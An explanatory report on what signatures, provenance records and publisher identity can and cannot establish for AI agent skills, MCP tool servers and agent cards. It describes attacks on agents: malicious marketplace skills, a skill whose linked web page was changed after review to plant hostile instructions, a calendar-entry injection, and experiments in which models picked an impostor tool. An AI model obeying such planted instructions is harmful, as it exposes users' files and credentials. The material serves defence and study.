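# Provenance tiers and signed attestations for AI agent components: what trust signals can and cannot establish

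## Agent components and the questions a trust signal answers

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program around it, called the harness, which carries out the model's commands by opening files, running scripts and calling web services, then returns the results to the model. Much of what an agent uses comes from strangers. Someone who wants an agent to fill in PDF forms can download a folder of instructions for that task, much as a programmer downloads a library. Trust signals are the evidence that accompanies such a download, such as a digital signature, a verified publisher name, a record of how the files were produced or a list of the parts inside. Many organisations use these signals to sort downloads into trust tiers, which determine what each download may do. Whether that is sensible depends on which questions each signal can answer.

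An agent component is anything third-party that an agent loads or calls. The newest kind is the skill, a folder of natural-language instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to perform one type of task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. Public marketplaces now offer hundreds of thousands of skills, and the major ones require no security review before publication.

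An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for requests between agents and outside programs. It may run on the user's machine or its operator's. When the project released a new version in July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. Agents also depend on ordinary software packages and on language models, which developers can download as files of trained weights. They also depend on agent cards, short files that advertise one agent's abilities and address to other agents.

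Tools and skills are easy to confuse. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a tool to a system call and a skill to a library routine. A tool performs one operation, such as a web search, through a fixed interface. A skill may call several tools, and it also specifies when to start, what order to take the steps in and when to stop.

### From author to agent

The running example in Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation is a skill named pdf-processing. Its folder contains a main file, SKILL.md, a guide to filling in forms, a reference document and a Python script. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires SKILL.md to open with a header that gives a name and a description, and allows four optional fields. None of the six fields is for a hash or a signature. The free-form metadata field can include an author's name, but anyone can enter any name there.

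The author has complete control of the folder at the start, and so does anyone who takes over the author's computer or accounts. The folder then usually goes to a source repository, where every maintainer and whoever runs the server can change it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard for protecting and recording the origin of software. Its threat list pairs each link in this chain with a real attack. A contractor with legitimate repository access at the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap pushed a change that redirected funds. Attackers broke into the PHP language's own source server and planted two malicious changes.

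A build system then turns source into an artifact, the exact files that users download and install. The system's operator can alter the artifact, as can anyone who controls the build settings or the packages that the build pulls in. In the standard example, attackers put an implant on the build platform of the software company SolarWinds. The implant added malicious behaviour during each build, so reviewing the source would not have revealed it. A skill is a folder of text and Python that needs no compiling, so many authors can publish the repository folder as it stands, in which case there is no build to record.

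The registry is the service where users find and download components. Whoever holds the publishing account can replace the files there, and so can the registry's staff or the operator of a mirror site. An attacker with leaked credentials did this to Codecov, a code-testing service, by uploading a malicious file to the storage its users downloaded from directly. An attacker can also publish a separate skill under a name similar to the genuine one's. Lookalike names were one of the main techniques in the ClawHavoc campaign of February 2026, which Li and colleagues trace to at least 1,184 malicious skills in one marketplace. The marketplace accepted uploads from any account more than a week old.

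Once the user installs pdf-processing, any program that can write to the skills folder can change it, and so can its author, through an update. Li and colleagues point out that the user's approval applies to the skill's identity, not to a particular version of its content, so a later version inherits the permission the user gave an earlier one. Removing a skill from the registry does not remove installed copies. A malicious campaign in July 2026 gathered more than 1.7 million installations. The hosting platforms deleted its entries within twelve hours of a warning, but copies survived in other repositories, on sites that had mirrored the listing and on users' machines.

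The last step is execution. According to Anthropic, the harness adds the skill's name and description, about 100 tokens, to the model's system prompt at startup. When a request matches the description, the model reads the rest of SKILL.md. If the instructions call for the Python script, the harness runs it and returns only the output, so the script's code never enters the model's context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. On Anthropic's API, the same skill runs in a container with no network access. If a skill with network access fetches a web page or package while running, the owner of that page or package can also change the outcome.

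### Hashes, keys and attestations

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, a one-byte change gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical method for finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash therefore identifies a file's exact content. Checking a file against an expected hash helps only if that hash comes from somewhere the attacker does not control, since someone who can replace the file on a download page can usually replace the hash printed beside it.

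Signatures deal with that weakness by means of a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, *sk*, secret and publishes the public key, *pk*. For a file *m*, the signer computes

σ = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*))

and anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), σ), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly those bytes. The mathematics stops at the key. Tying the key to a person or a company takes a separate piece of evidence, and signing systems differ largely in how they supply it.

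A bare signature also doesn't specify what the signer meant. It might mean "we made this", "we tested this", or "this may go into production", so the two sides have to agree on the meaning beforehand. SLSA's *Software attestations* addresses this by putting the claim in a signed statement, called an attestation. Its subject identifies the artifact, usually by its hash, and its predicate contains the claim. For example, a build service might attest that the archive with a certain hash was built from a certain commit (one recorded state of the source) using a certain build script. The signature establishes who made the claim, but confidence that the claim is true depends on how far one trusts the build service.

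An identity token lets an automated system prove who it is without a stored password that someone could steal. It is a short-lived credential in which one service certifies to another which person or automated workflow is making a request. In a worked example on the blog Engineer in Tokyo, which uses the code-hosting site GitHub, the resulting signing certificate contains the address of GitHub's token service, the repository, the workflow file, the branch, the commit and a note that the job ran on GitHub's own machines. The workflow then uses the matching key to sign an attestation about the build. The certificate gives details about the job that ran but doesn't show whether the job's author meant well.

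npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python, store the packages themselves, while the official MCP Registry stores only descriptions that point to a package elsewhere or to a remote server's address. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the registry ties each server's name to a verified GitHub account or internet domain, and leaves code scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that reuse its data. A listing in the MCP Registry is therefore evidence of who controls a server's name, but not of whether its code is safe.

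### Five questions

People who ask whether a component is "trusted" are usually asking several questions at once. The table lists them separately, with the kind of answer a user of the PDF skill might get. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

| Question | Signal that addresses it | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the bytes the publisher released? | Hash and signature | Yes, the hash matches the signed one |
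| Who released them? | Signature tied to a verified publisher identity | The GitHub account "example-docs" |
| How did they come to be made? | Build provenance, an attestation of source, build system and settings | The project's release workflow, from one named commit |
| What do they contain? | Software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components | One script and eleven Python packages |
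| What will they do when this agent runs them? | None from provenance alone | |

The first four questions concern the artifact's past and contents, which are the same for everyone who downloads it. The fifth concerns the future, and its answer depends on the agent, the user's request and the accessible files, so even an accurate record of origin cannot answer it.

For example, Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Cato CTRL, a security group, built a skill that presented itself as a GIF converter. Its script installed ransomware while returning harmless output to the agent. If the makers had signed the skill under their verified names, built it on a well-protected service and listed every package inside, the answers in all four upper rows would be true, and the ransomware would still run. The SLSA standard explicitly excludes code quality and producers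 who set out to make malicious software from its scope.

Some attestations do bear on the fifth question. A reviewer can sign a verdict, and a scanning service can sign a test result. How much weight these attestations deserve depends on the quality of the review or scan, which a signature does not improve.

### What differs from ordinary software

Anthropic advises users to treat using a skill like installing software. The comparison is exact for the bundled scripts but not for the instructions, because the text of SKILL.md does nothing until a model interprets it. In the formal definition used by Jiang and colleagues, a skill contains a policy π, which maps what the agent has observed and done so far to its next action. If the policy is a Python function, the file contains the whole mapping, but if it is written in English, the file contains only part of it and the model supplies the rest.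 Two agents can therefore have byte-identical copies of a skill, with the same valid signature, and act differently.

The text also has no built-in limits. Li and colleagues write 𝒜 for all the actions open to an agent, such as file operations, network calls and new processes, and 𝒟 for the actions that a skill declares. Installing a skill in effect grants 𝒜, and the undeclared actions, 𝒜 \ 𝒟, stay available in every later session. A harness can shrink 𝒜 by isolating the agent from files and networks. The skill format also has an optional field, allowed-tools, in which authors name the tools a skill may use, but it doesn't require harnesses to enforce that field. Claude Code applies it when authorising tool use, while Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it.

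*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) rates a tool as verifiable before use by its schema (the formal description of its inputs and outputs), and a skill as only partly verifiable. A schema describes the form of a call but gives little information about what the tool does when called. MCP also lets a server label its tools, for example as read-only, but a March 2026 post on these labels acknowledges that an untrusted server can claim to be read-only and still delete the user's files (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

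Remote tools raise a further difficulty because the user never receives the program. The agent's software asks the server for a list of its tools, and the draft Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification allows that list to change over time. Since July 2026, each list has included the length of time the client may treat it as fresh. The accepted MCP proposal behind this feature describes that time as an estimate, not a guarantee, and a server may change its list sooner. The server's operator can also change the code that answers the calls without changing the list. A client could hash the tool descriptions to detect changes in them, but it cannot hash a program on someone else's computer. Websites have always worked this way, but a browser keeps a web page away from the user's files, whereas an agent may pass them to a remote tool as part of its job.

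Finally, components change one another's risks. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, take in untrusted text and send messages out. Any one of the three may be harmless, but together they let a stranger write text that makes the agent send private data out of the machine. Model Context Protocol cites a demonstration with a calendar server, a tool that runs code and a hostile calendar entry. The setup wrongly assumed that text in a calendar is only data. The hostile text arrived in an invitation, so checking the signatures on both tools would not have revealed a problem.

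## Signatures: who approved which bytes

To check a signature, a user needs the file, the signature and the signer's public key. A key that arrives in the same download as the file is no safer than a hash printed beside it, so the user has to get the key some other way. The simplest way, called pinning, is to get the publisher's key once, store it, and then accept only files whose signatures verify against it.

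### Signing with a pinned key

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, sets out a scheme of this kind for skills. The publisher writes a manifest *M*, a short structured description that includes a version number, the name of the signing key and the capabilities the skill needs. The publisher then signs the manifest and the skill's content together, so that a released skill has three parts:

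Skill = (*M*, content, σ)

The person who runs the agent keeps a list of accepted public keys, called the trust root. When the harness starts, before it reads any outside text, it looks up the key that *M* names in this list and checks σ against the exact bytes of *M* and the content. If either step fails, the harness does not load the skill. It also locks the list so that an agent that later reads a hostile message cannot add the attacker's key.

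All of this depends on the private key staying private for years. Someone who steals it can sign new files that look as genuine as the old ones, and the publisher then has to get every user to replace the pinned key. According to Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026), a theft also casts doubt on everything the key ever signed, and most teams avoid the burden by not signing.

### Signing with Sigstore

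Sigstore, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), replaces the long-lived key with a login. Suppose Alice maintains a skill and wants to sign a release.

1. Her signing program creates a new key pair in memory.
2. She logs in to an identity provider, such as GitHub or Google, and receives an identity token. An automated workflow gets its token from the service it runs on.
3. The program sends the token and the new public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token, issues a certificate that ties the key to Alice's identity for a few minutes, and enters the certificate in a public log.
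4. The program signs the artifact and sends its hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a second public log, which returns a signed timestamp.
5. The program destroys the private key.

Bob, who wants to install the skill, has to know beforehand that he expects Alice's signature, and from which identity provider. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes the checks his program then makes. The certificate must come from Fulcio, name Alice and appear in Fulcio's log. The signature must match the artifact. Finally, Rekor's timestamp must fall within the life of the certificate:

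*t*(issued) ≤ *t*(logged) ≤ *t*(expired)

The certificate will normally have expired long before Bob sees it, but he only needs to know that Alice signed while it was valid. If her program had failed to destroy the key and a thief found it a week later, Rekor would give the thief's signature a timestamp later than the certificate's expiry.

Bob still relies on pinned keys, but they are now Sigstore's own. Sigstore's *Security model* describes a root of trust shared among five keyholders from different companies and universities. Bob must also decide whose signature he expects. Anyone with a Google account can get a valid Sigstore signature, so a check that accepts any identity establishes almost nothing. IBM signs its Granite language models with Sigstore, and IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to look for one particular IBM email address.

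### What the public log adds

Rekor only accepts additions. Its operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, the root. For four entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄,

root = H( H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄) ),

where ‖ joins two strings. This structure is a Merkle tree. Changing or deleting an old entry changes the root, and outsiders who kept an earlier root can detect the difference. It also makes lookups cheap, since about twenty hashes are enough to prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million.

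Nobody vets the entries in a transparency log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's identity can sign a malicious release, and the log will record it like any other. But the attacker can't hide that record afterwards, while other traces of a release, such as build logs and release pages, are easier to delete or disguise. A maintainer who runs a monitoring program on the log is notified whenever someone signs with her identity, so she can respond to a signing she didn't make.

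The notice arrives after the signing, so it can't help a user who installs the malicious version in the meantime. It also depends on someone monitoring the log for misuse, which Fulcio leaves to the owners of the identities. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* mentions a monitor at Purdue University that checks that Rekor's old entries stay in place. This would expose a dishonest log operator, but a release forged in Alice's name would appear as a normal new entry, and only Alice is likely to recognise it as wrong. According to Trail of Bits, a hosted service that would send such alerts to any subscriber was still only planned in December 2025, and maintainers had to set up the monitor themselves.

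### What a valid signature proves

A signature that verifies against a pinned key proves that someone with the matching private key signed exactly these bytes. To conclude that the publisher signed them, one must also assume that the user pinned the right key and that nobody else had the private key. A signature alone also doesn't reliably show when the bytes were signed.

A Sigstore signature shows that someone who could log in to provider *P* as identity *I* signed the bytes with hash *h* at about time *t*. This holds only while several outside parties do their jobs, and Sigstore lists what an attacker gains by taking over each of them.

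| Party under the attacker's control | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Alice's account | Sign anything that users accept from Alice |
| The identity provider | Sign as anyone who has an account there |
| Fulcio | Issue certificates in anyone's name, from any provider |
| Rekor | Misdate a signature so that an expired certificate passes, or deny that a genuine entry exists |
| Sigstore's root of trust | Replace Fulcio and both logs |

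The first row is the most common worry in practice, and it concerns who is behind a name. Even if every party is honest, the signature doesn't establish whether Alice should have signed the file or whether the file is any good.

### Old and withdrawn versions

A signature stays valid even after the publisher stops endorsing the version it covers. If version 1.2 of a skill has a security hole and version 1.3 fixes it, both have valid signatures, so an attacker who controls a mirror can keep serving 1.2, which is called a rollback attack. Metere's scheme counters this with a version number that only increases, and the harness rejects any manifest older than one it has already received. A new user's harness has received neither version, so it will accept 1.2, as will the harness of an existing user whom the attacker has kept from receiving 1.3.

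The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for software updates that dates back to 2009, closes most of this gap by adding signed statements about the repository as a whole. Four roles, normally with separate keys, sign them:

- The root role names the keys that the other roles may use.
- The targets role lists the hash and size of every file on offer.
- The snapshot role lists the current version number of each targets list.
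- The timestamp role signs the hash of the newest snapshot, and does so again at short intervals.

A user's program starts from root keys that came with it and fetches the timestamp statement first. It accepts a new statement only if the version number is no lower than the last one it saw and the expiry date has not passed. The Update Framework's *Security* describes an indefinite freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps replaying old statements. This attack fails once the old timestamp expires, even if the program has no record of newer versions. The snapshot prevents an attacker from combining genuine lists that were never current together.

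To withdraw a bad version, the targets role signs a new list without it, and programs with fresh statements stop installing it. But until the old timestamp expires, an attacker can still show the old list to users who have not seen the new one. As with any removal, copies already installed remain.

These guarantees depend on careful programming. Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-29173* records a flaw in go-tuf, a TUF program. Its rollback check compared the version in each new statement with zero instead of with the stored version, so every version passed.

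### Signed models and skills

A language model comes as many files, and an attacker who can swap one of them may not need to touch the rest. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that puts them all under one signature. The signing program hashes each file *f*, writes a list of names and hashes,

*L* = { (name₁, H(*f*₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(*f*ₙ)) },

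and signs the list. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself stays as it was. The list can include the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads) and datasets. Publishers can sign with a bare key, a company certificate or Sigstore. The standard program leaves out files belonging to the version-control system git, according to *model-signing 1.1.1*. NVIDIA signs its models just before it publishes them in its catalogue, which means that a model somebody poisoned during training would get a valid signature too.

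NVIDIA also uses the format for skills. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the signature is a file named skill.oms.sig at the top of the skill's folder, and that by default it covers every other file and subfolder. Strict verification fails if someone has changed or added a file, but an optional setting ignores added files. NVIDIA recommends the strict check for production releases, but the sample command in its announcement of the scheme includes the optional setting. A user who copies that command will get a valid result even if someone has added an unsigned script to the folder.

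The instructions also tell users to get the certificate for checking the signature from the same GitHub repository that holds the skills. If users download a skill and the certificate on the same day, the check protects them against a mirror that serves altered files and against later changes on their own machine. It does not protect them against someone who controls the repository and can replace the skill, the signature and the certificate together. A user who had pinned an earlier copy of the certificate would notice that it had changed.

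In NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, a signature is meant only to show that the skill NVIDIA shipped is the skill it reviewed. The signature covers the whole skill, but the pipeline's security scan skips certain folders, including those holding the evaluation files, so a valid signature on a file doesn't mean the scanner read it.

### One changed line and one changed web page

Suppose the pdf-processing skill has three files and a signature of this kind, and the user applies the strict check. One line of SKILL.md tells the agent to save finished forms in the output folder. Another tells it to read the current rules on a tax office's web page before filling in a tax form. The table shows what happens if somebody changes "output folder" to "shared folder" in the first instruction, or if the web page's owner changes a rule. The hashes are invented and shortened.

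| | At signing | After the change to SKILL.md | After the change to the web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | 3fa9… | b71c… | 3fa9… |
| forms.md | 88d2… | 88d2… | 88d2… |
| fill_form.py | c40e… | c40e… | c40e… |
| Web page | not in the list | not in the list | not in the list |
| Result of the check | valid | invalid | valid |
| What the agent reads | original | changed | changed |

The signature covers the sentence containing the page's address, and that sentence has not changed. The author could copy the rules into the skill's folder, where the signature would cover them, but would then have to sign a new release each time the tax office changed a rule.

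Researchers at the firm Air Security tried the second kind of change on real users in June 2026. Li and colleagues report that they got a skill through review in a community repository and advertised it on Instagram. The skill pointed to a documentation page the researchers controlled, and they added hostile instructions to the page only after the skill had passed review and gained users. They gained control of more than 26,000 agents. None of the scanners they ran on the skill found anything, and a hash of the skill's own files would have stayed the same throughout. The firm also examined 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, about one in eight, rely on outside instructions that nobody has reason to think will stay unchanged. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) sensibly advises users to inspect every address a skill refers to, but an inspection only shows what is on the page at the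 time.

Software dependencies leave a similar gap. In January 2026 the security firm SafeDep demonstrated it with a script that named a package without specifying a version. The installer fetched the current version each time the script ran, so the package's publisher could change the skill's behaviour without changing a signed file. The skill's author can easily prevent this by including a lockfile, which records the exact version and hash of each package, in the signed folder. The signature then covers the packages too.

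A user's approval normally attaches to a skill's name, so it carries over when the skill is updated. Li and colleagues suggest binding approval to a hash of the content instead, so that any new version needs fresh consent. They acknowledge that users would then face a prompt at every update, and they propose asking again only when a change is likely to have a large enough effect on behaviour. That effect is difficult to judge, and the amount of changed text would be a poor guide, because three lines were enough to redirect an agent in one experiment they cite.

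### Signed tool servers and agent cards

A user of a remote tool server has no files to hash. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol requires neither a cryptographic identity for servers nor any protection of their content. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) adds that the protocol has no way to pin the version of a tool description. Two proposals would add signatures that cover different things.

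In *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026), the server publishes a small signed document at a fixed address. The signature covers up to nine fields: the format version, the server's identifier, its publisher, its own version, a clearance level for sensitive data, a capabilities entry that marks it as an MCP server, the name of the signing key, an optional verification level and an optional list of hosts. It does not cover the server's tools. The user's side keeps a separate list of the tool names it will call, which stops the agent from using a new tool but not a listed tool whose behavior has changed. Metere accepts this limit and leaves such changes to a separate monitor, which would compare each tool's description with the one it recorded after admission.

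In a test of the scheme, a language model produced 14,378 distinct forged documents, and the verifier rejected them all. The model had no private key, so the result is evidence that the verifier works, but the test did not cover servers that misuse a genuine signature. A smaller set of attacks showed that an earlier verifier accepted a valid document on a host it was not meant for. The list of hosts is meant to prevent this, but it is optional, and a document without it works on any host. Only the signing key has an expiry date, so until then an attacker can present an old document that the signer no longer stands by. The scheme also has no online channel for revoking a compromised key.

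*ETDI*, a 2025 proposal by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, signs the tools themselves. Each signature covers the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version and permissions. The user's program stores a hash of the definition the user approved and asks for approval again if the definition changes, even if the version number doesn't. If the server presents an older version, the program logs a warning and follows a local policy for handling it.

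*ETDI* uses the example of a wallpaper tool that, some weeks after approval, starts searching the user's documents for financial information. Bhatt and colleagues argue that their scheme would prevent this, partly because a tool's definition can include a hash of the formal description of the service behind it. Any change in what the tool does would require a new signed version, but the scheme relies on the provider to follow that rule. A dishonest provider could change the program without changing its formal description, and all the hashes would still match. Because the scheme detects changes to what a provider declares, it is a good defence against outsiders who tamper with definitions but a weak one against the provider.

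Agent cards are small enough to sign whole. Red Hat's engineers do this in Rossoctl, their software for managing agents on Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines. An automated workflow signs the card through Sigstore when it builds the agent. The software puts the card's fields into a standard order and layout before hashing, so the signature stays valid if the file is reformatted but not if the agent's address or an advertised skill changes. While the agent is running, a second check confirms that the card belongs to the program presenting it. Neither check establishes that the agent has the skills it advertises, and Red Hat leaves that to separate work.

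The engineers also wanted teams to adopt signing gradually, so Rossoctl can report failures without acting on them. Even its strict mode blocks only cards whose signature fails and lets unsigned cards through. Someone who can replace a card can therefore leave out the signature, and the agent will stay in service unless an administrator notices that its card has no recorded origin.

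## Publisher identity: who stands behind a name

A valid signature leads back to a name, such as an email address or a GitHub repository, and shows that whoever controlled that name approved the file. This evidence is stronger when the name was harder to get. Some names take a few minutes and a sign-up form to get, while others take years of work on a project.

### Four kinds of identity

Most registries identify a publisher only by an account. The registry checks a password and often a second factor, such as a code from a phone. This shows that today's uploader has access to the same account that was used last month, but not who the uploader is. An attacker can open a new account for free or break into someone else's.

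Verifying an organisation takes more than a login. The weakest form requires proof that the organisation controls an internet domain, which the official MCP Registry accepts as grounds for a server's name. Anyone can register an unused domain, including one that resembles a company's. Authorities that issue certificates for signing commercial software go further and compare the applicant's details with official company records. To get a certificate, an attacker has to set up a company, borrow the papers of an existing one, or steal a certificate from a firm that already has one.

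Trusted publishing identifies an automated job instead of a person. npm introduced it in July 2025, following a standard that PyPI and RubyGems also use. A release from GitHub goes as follows:

1. The maintainer tells npm which repository and which workflow file may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token.
3. npm compares the token with the maintainer's entry. If they match, npm returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
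4. npm adds build provenance to the release automatically, as GitHub (2025) announced at the launch.

The maintainer no longer has to store a password, but an attacker who can change the workflow, or the code it runs, can publish without one. In 2026 attackers released malicious packages through TanStack's own publishing setup, as SLSA (2026) describes, and through Red Hat's, according to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026). npm's documentation describes the workflow as an addition to traditional authentication, so setting it up does not by itself block someone who has stolen an older credential.

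Users infer a publisher's reputation from the age of its account, its downloads and its history of releases without trouble; no authority issues it. An attacker can earn a good reputation by doing honest work for a while, or acquire one by buying a project from an owner who has lost interest in it.

| Kind of identity | What the checker sees | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A working login | An email address, or someone else's login |
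| Organisation | Control of a domain, or an entry in a company register | A lookalike domain, a shell company or a stolen certificate |
| Workflow | A token that matches a registered repository and workflow | Write access to that repository, or to something its workflow runs |
| Reputation | A history of releases and users | Time, money to buy a project, or someone else's account |

All of these usually depend on an account. A workflow belongs to a repository, the repository belongs to an account, and a company's employees log in with accounts too.

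### ClawHavoc and the week-old account

The ClawHavoc campaign took place on ClawHub, the marketplace for skills that extend OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. At the time, ClawHub required only that publishers have a week-old GitHub account. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by a security company's response team, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January seven accounts uploaded 386 more, 354 of them from a single account.

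The security firm Koi (2026) disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and Google Workspace helpers, and 29 of them used variations on ClawHub's name. Their instructions told users they needed to install another program, which stole passwords and wallet keys.

Reports of the campaign's size differ widely because the investigators counted different things. Koi examined every skill on the marketplace at the time, while Antiy CERT went through ClawHub's history, including skills the operators had since removed. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, assessed skills against a standard list of security risks for language-model applications.

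| Count | Skills examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 | 341, of which 335 belonged to ClawHavoc |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February | ClawHub's history | 1,184 packages from 12 accounts |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 "likely malicious" |

Li and colleagues' figure of nearly 1,200 for ClawHavoc comes from Antiy CERT. It covers all the malicious packages Antiy CERT found, including several that Koi had placed outside the campaign because they worked differently. The only exact count of ClawHavoc itself is therefore Koi's initial 335, although Koi later reported that the campaign had grown. Estimates of the share of examined skills that were malicious include about 2% in *ClawdPwned*, 12% in Koi's first audit, and about 17% from the security company Bitdefender, as cited by Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42 (2026).

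In Antiy CERT's data, two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages, or 90%. There may have been fewer people than accounts, since a researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) found that the ClawHavoc skills he examined all used the same control server.

Requiring signatures would have changed little. Each account could have signed its own uploads, and every signature would have been valid. The password-stealing program for Macs was signed, but with a kind of signature that anyone can make without a developer certificate from Apple, so it didn't identify anyone.

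Account names did make the malicious skills easier to group and remove, but only if someone acted on them. On 5 February, 60 packages from one known account were still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. Unit 42 later found five more malicious skills that had been available between February and May, by which time ClawHub had started scanning uploads. ClawHub's operators then banned the accounts and deleted the skills. But under the February rule, a banned publisher could return with a new GitHub account after a week.

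### The npm naming flaw

ClawHub hardly checked its publishers. npm's trusted publishing checked them, but until October 2026 it could accept the wrong party because it identified a repository by a name that someone else could later acquire.

*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers at Bloom Security found. npm recorded a package's repository in the form owner/name. GitHub gives every owner and repository a permanent number and includes these numbers in its identity tokens, but npm didn't check them. If a maintainer renamed, transferred or deleted the repository, the old name could become available, and whoever registered it could publish new versions of the package.

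The flaw applied only if the named repository had never published a version of the package, because npm relied on the name alone until the first successful release (The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026). The exposed maintainers had presumably set up trusted publishing but kept releasing versions another way.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together have over a million downloads a month. GitHub permanently retires some popular repository names when an owner's account disappears, and Bloom says it counted only names that someone could still claim. Nobody knows whether an attacker ever used the flaw. Bloom tested it from start to finish only on its own package and repositories.

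A release published this way would also have had valid build provenance. The provenance would have identified the attacker's repository by the victim's old name, so a user who compared names would have seen nothing wrong.

Bloom reported the problem on 6 June 2026, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing entry now expires after 48 hours unless the workflow successfully publishes a release, which ties the entry to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that it is unclear from GitHub's statement whether this also applies to entries used to publish before the change.

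Other researchers had warned about recycled names earlier. Tal Skverer reported the general problem to several companies in February 2025. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* (2026) points out that PyPI compares the owner's permanent number by design, while npm asked maintainers to type in names. BoostSecurity warned that the risk was real if npm didn't translate those names into numbers internally.

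GitHub's first fix had a similar flaw. In April 2026 it began offering tokens in which a hyphen joined each name to its number. GitHub allows hyphens in organisation names, so a stranger could register an organisation whose entire name was another organisation's name, a hyphen and that organisation's number. An outside system that compared only the text could not distinguish the two. GitHub withdrew the feature about an hour after BoostSecurity's report and later restored it with an @ sign in place of the hyphen, because these names cannot contain @.

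Agents make such flaws more serious because they install packages often and with little review. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and up to 350 on a developer's. These figures come from organisations that Bloom monitors and may not hold elsewhere. Bloom also reports that it stopped one customer's agent from installing an exposed package, though this doesn't mean anyone had tampered with it.

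### MCP tools from the wrong provider

An agent connected to several MCP servers can make a similar mistake when it chooses a tool. MCP requires each tool name to be unique within a server, but two servers may use the same name. The model chooses between their tools from what it can see:

tool = (name, description, input format, other metadata)

None of these has to include a verified provider, so an agent can call a tool from the wrong server. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) calls this failure provider misbinding and measures how often it happens.

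In their experiment, an honest server offered a tool that fetched a dataset and stored it. A hostile server offered one tool with either the same name or an unrelated one. The hostile tool's description was unrelated, copied from the honest tool, or similar to the honest one with added claims such as "officially verified". Its input format either accepted the same request as the honest tool or did not. These choices gave 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions.

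The researchers tested five models with ten wordings of the request and ran each one five times, giving 50 trials per model in each condition and 3,000 in all. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model chose the hostile tool, for six of the twelve conditions. Numbers in brackets are the percentage in which it asked the user or declined to choose.

| Hostile tool | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
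|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name only | 0 (2) | 0 | 0 (20) | 2 | 0 |
| Same name, copied description | 0 (22) | 0 | 0 (46) | 0 | 0 |
| Same name, copied description, compatible inputs | 6 (94) | 100 | 84 (16) | 100 | 100 |
| Same name, claims of authority, compatible inputs | 26 (74) | 100 | 70 (30) | 96 | 100 |
| Other name, copied description, compatible inputs | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other name, claims of authority, compatible inputs | 0 (22) | 50 | 42 (56) | 4 | 20 |

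A shared name alone caused few failures. Failures became common when the hostile tool also had a matching description and could accept the same request. In the third row, three of the models chose the hostile tool every time, even though half of the ten wordings stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

In that row's 250 trials, no model chose the honest tool first. If the models had been guessing between two tools that looked alike, they should have chosen the honest one about half the time. Something else must have favoured the hostile tool, perhaps its place in the list, which Anbiaee and colleagues do not report varying. The row is good evidence that the models lacked the information to choose correctly, but the exact percentages may depend on details of the setup.

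Some of the other numbers are unstable too. When the researchers repeated the last row with five different unrelated names, GPT-5.4's average rose from 4% to 25%, and the result depended heavily on the name. When the hostile tools had the same name, an unrelated description and compatible inputs, offering ten instead of one raised Qwen3.7 Max's figure from 40% to 100% but lowered DeepSeek V3's from 28% to zero.

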